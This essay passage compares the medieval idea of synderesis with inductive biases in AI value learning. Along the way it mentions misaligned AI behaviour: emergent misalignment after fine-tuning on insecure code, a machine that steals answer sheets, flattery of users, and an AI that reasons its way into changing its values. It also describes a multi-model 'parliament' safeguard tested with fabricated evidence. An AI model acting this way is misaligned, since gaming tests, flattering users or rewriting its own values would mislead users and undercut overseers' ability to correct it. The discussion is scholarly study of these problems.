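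A model that reads its constitution while answering can cite it, but the cited principle may not have produced the answer. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) warns that a language model can write "reasoning-shaped text" that does not reflect valid reasoning. Similarly, the principles people cite for their verdicts on trolley problems often don't fit those verdicts.

### What experience can change

Ockham imagines a man who takes reasonable care to check that a beggar is needy, then gives him money. The beggar turns out to be a rich man in disguise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas would merely excuse such an innocent mistake, while Ockham considers the gift virtuous. Either way, the mistake does not change the principle of helping people in extreme need.

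Suppose that ten impostors in a row deceive him. On the classical account, he should change his beliefs about beggars and keep the principle that he should help the needy. A machine that lost a point for each of the ten gifts could learn that most beggars are impostors, or it could learn not to help the needy. Both lessons fit the penalties, so unless its designer has protected the principle, the machine has no basis for revising its beliefs about beggars instead.

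Aristotle and Ockham both thought that people learn some principles from experience, so classical reasoning does not run only from principles to cases. Aquinas also thought that bad customs could erase the more detailed precepts. Learners, meanwhile, cannot revise everything, because even one that learns overhypotheses needs a highest prior that it did not learn. Both accounts therefore place revisable beliefs under something fixed. For Aquinas the fixed part is moral, while for a learner it may be only an expectation that rules of the same kind resemble one another.

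Aquinas held that no upbringing, however bad, could remove synderesis, but training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its behavior on unrelated subjects. A designer who wanted the stability of synderesis would have to protect part of the system from further training. That would be a serious mistake if the protected part contained something like Philip's principle about blasphemers.

### Knowing the good and wanting it

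Aquinas says that synderesis urges people towards good and murmurs at evil. An accurate model of human values need not motivate its owner to act on them. A con artist, for example, can understand what people value and use that knowledge to cheat them. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", which could be quite different from what its makers intended. The machine might understand their intentions perfectly without adopting them.

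Bonaventure places conscience in the intellect and synderesis in the will, which fits this situation better than Aquinas's scheme does. A prior about human norms belongs with the intellect, because it helps a machine work out what people would say about the nurse. A bias can also influence which goal a network acquires, as it did in CoinRun, but a tendency to acquire a goal is not itself a desire. The nearest thing to synderesis is a reward like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, which would make other people's suffering unpleasant to the learner whether or not it knew any rules. Inferring what people value gives a machine part of a conscience in Bonaventure's sense, but its designer still has to supply the synderesis.

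Trained assistants act on what they have learned about values, for instance by refusing to help with a crime. Tabaczek considers whether an AI could have an *appetite* in Aquinas's sense. If an appetite is only an inclination towards what suits a thing's nature, even inanimate objects can have one. He sees emotions, which Aquinas thought moral virtue involves, as a greater difficulty, and he doubts that an AI could intuitively grasp first principles.

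This sense of appetite is too broad to support the comparison, because it also covers a machine that steals answer sheets to pass exams. Bonaventure's synderesis inclines people specifically to moral good, and it survives even in someone too hardened to feel it. A badly trained machine may have no good inclination to revive. Brief training on harmless examples restored one misaligned model's good behaviour, which slightly resembles reviving such an inclination. But hostile prompts brought misalignment back in other models, so the bad inclination may be just as durable.

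### Where the authority comes from

Aquinas trusted the principles of synderesis because he believed that God's wisdom directs every creature to its proper end, animals by instinct and humans through reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought these principles give people some insight into what human life is for. An inductive bias comes from evolution or a designer, and neither guarantees that the bias will lead to moral truth. Hauser accepts a similar limit on his theory of moral grammar, which he says describes people's moral judgements, not what they ought to do.

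*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that the origin of our values gives us reason to doubt them. It adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an *evolutionary debunking argument*, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The argument combines the causal claim that selection shaped our values with the claim that selection does not track moral truth.

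Some of these arguments target all moral values. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so selection is extremely unlikely to have given us values that match those truths. Others are narrower. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence, and François Jaquet tries to debunk the values that come from favouring our own species.

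A calculation shows how much depends on the source of the belief. Suppose that you would give a moral claim a 50 per cent chance of being true if you set aside your inborn conviction that it is. How much the conviction should add depends on how likely its source was to produce it in each case:

| Source of the conviction | Chance of producing it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Your confidence afterwards |
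| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pill that always works | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A process that tracks truth poorly | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| An infallible guide | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A modern follower of Aquinas can accept everything biologists say about evolution and add that God used it to give people true principles. That moves synderesis from the first row to the last, but only for those who share the belief about God. Even then, the principles have to stay true. Ockham held that God could make murder right tomorrow, in which case an inborn principle against murder would mislead people. Some scholars have suggested that Ockham abandoned synderesis for this reason, but the historian Michael Baylor, who sets out their explanation, finds it implausible. Similarly, in machine learning, a bias that suits one environment can fail in another.

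Some critics of debunking arguments don't appeal to God. Dale and Saad note that when an argument would overturn a large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. Another option is to say that moral facts depend on human attitudes, as the facts of etiquette do, so that evolution shaped the facts as well as our beliefs about them. But if moral truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, learning about evolution might still lead them to give up a particular belief, such as that wasting food is always wrong. The calculation also needed a starting figure of 50 per cent, and if evolution distorted even our sense of what is plausible, as the most sweeping version of debunking holds, nobody has a trustworthy figure to start from.

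An AI could apply the same reasoning to itself. It would know that people influenced its initial values and are imperfectly rational products of natural selection. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could prevent this by removing the arguments from its training data. The premises are scattered across large datasets, and an AI that noticed the gap might infer that the missing arguments gave it good reason to change its values. They would rather AIs change their values too little than too much, and want AIs to let human overseers correct them. They also think an AI would need "carefully tuned inductive biases" to respond well to such arguments, because it would have to judge subtle analogies. A learner that questions one of its biases therefore has to rely on others.

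A designer also has to answer a question that Aquinas could refer to God. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks who has the right to choose an AI's principles, and on what basis. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes how this choice could matter less if objective moral truths exist, because an AI that was a genuine moral agent could track those truths as a rational agent and would align with them whatever its designers wanted. Moral principles would then have an authority that did not depend on human nature. But a machine could perhaps discover moral truths and remain indifferent to them, so calling it a genuine moral agent assumes that it also has the motive to follow them, which Bonaventure placed in the will.

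### One human nature, many architectures

Medieval writers thought that everyone had synderesis, including Cain. Modern nativists similarly look for principles of moral judgement that are "universal and uniform across the species" (*Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*). But machine biases vary with the design, and even with the range from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. A Thomist can treat a moral principle shared by all people as evidence of their common nature, whereas several machines may share one simply because their makers used similar methods.

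Dale and Saad propose using this variety in a parliament of AIs that differ in architecture, training data or instructions, and that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their simplest example, engineers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4, one to reason as a utilitarian, one as a defender of strict duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The three receive fabricated evidence that evolution produced the belief that early death is bad, for reasons unrelated to moral truth. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. One vote against is enough to block the action.

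If each of the three members would wrongly vote to kill one time in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would do so one time in a thousand. But copies of the same model share most of what they have learned. If the mistake came from that shared learning, all three could make it together, and the risk would be close to one in ten.

Machines vary more than people do, but the difference is one of degree. Models with different designs may be trained on much of the same text, and all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned. People also differ in their concern for others, as psychopaths show. A medieval writer could answer that psychopaths have synderesis but that something prevents it from working. Nobody can assume that machines have a shared starting point of this kind. AISafety.info's *What are inductive biases?* says it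 would help to know which learning processes favour the patterns that human minds use, and only experiments can show which ones do.

### Aristotle and Mencius as alternatives

Aristotle's account, in which people start without principles and become good or bad through practice, fits a trained network better than synderesis does. But his account is circular, because moral virtue and practical wisdom each require the other. ThinkND reports Torralba's view that Aquinas avoids this circularity with synderesis, which gives everyone some moral knowledge to start from. Synderesis also allows a person with a bad upbringing to reform.

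A learner can also escape the circle by improving a little at a time. A child with slightly better habits notices slightly more of what matters, which helps her improve her habits further. But somebody has to correct her at the beginning, and she may have no way to discover that her teachers were wrong. The CoinRun agent was in that position as long as every coin was at the right-hand end.

Mencius's sprouts resemble Byrnes's social rewards, and they fit humans better than they fit today's language models. A language model learning to predict text has no equivalent of alarm at seeing a child about to fall into a well. Training rewards it equally for predicting that a bystander will help or walk away, as long as the prediction matches the text. Adding a social reward would give the model something like a sprout, but Mencius doesn't explain how the resulting compassion would extend to the right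 beings. Aristotle doesn't explain how the mind generalises either. An inductive bias supplies what is missing, so the modern idea works more naturally as an addition to these two accounts than as a translation of synderesis.

### Is practical wisdom a regularity?

Groff and Symons draw the opposite lesson from Aristotle. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine trained on enough praiseworthy decisions could acquire "nice teenager" morality, meaning reliably good responses to familiar situations. But Aristotle's wise person also has *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which lets her see when to break a rule and what to do instead. They argue that no rule, however long and complicated, can capture this ability, and that no set of examples contains it. The only rule is to do what a wise person would do, which gives little guidance to people who aren't already wise.

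Groff and Symons's main examples require someone to rank different kinds of value. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away. You then get a chance to see Primus, a rock band you have wanted to hear live all your life, but you would have to stay overnight. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, while Groff and Symons think some adults would forgive you for going. A harder case is Paul Gauguin, who abandoned his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. Some people excuse him because of his paintings, but few would excuse a bad painter who did the same.

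A machine trained to respect two values would need a way to decide between them. Engineers could give it a third set of examples showing when each value takes priority, but Groff and Symons ask whether that training would need to be ranked too. They see no master task that could settle the ranking.

Groff and Symons accept that their argument will not convince utilitarians or followers of Kant, who don't think morality requires phronesis. Even on Aristotle's terms, the argument seems to prove too much. They insist that wise judgements are not arbitrary. If a wise person excuses one broken promise and condemns another, the two must differ in some relevant way. Her verdicts therefore depend on features of the situation, even if nobody can list them all. Neural networks often learn to respond to features that nobody can list, as when they recognise faces.

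Groff and Symons would answer that practical situations are always changing, so a fixed set of examples cannot prepare a machine for them. But wise people have also had only finite experience. Aristotle thought that the young lack practical wisdom because they lack experience, which implies that a limited amount of experience can be enough. If a person learns from limited experience how to judge a new case, she must have brought something to it that her examples did not contain. Groff and Symons call this a rational power, but it might also be a very good inductive bias, and they have not shown that only humans can have one.

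The regress of rankings also has a partial answer. A preference model that scores whole answers already weighs honesty against kindness, because it has to rate which of two answers is better overall, though it may weigh them badly. Groff and Symons expect machines to conform to whatever is normal in their training data, and *Architectural Wisdom* describes two such failures in language models: repeating common opinions because they are common, and flattering users because people reward agreement more than correction. It also notes that a system without lasting memory cannot learn from its failures. Engineers can work on these faults, although they are serious.

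*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) suggests a deeper obstacle. A planner's wisdom depends on her place in a network of institutions, and she has to keep renewing it, while a model learns from a fixed snapshot of data. This may be a permanent limit on machines, or models may only lack experience of working in an institution. One could test this by having a machine work in a planning office for ten years, where it could remember its mistakes and had to answer to colleagues.
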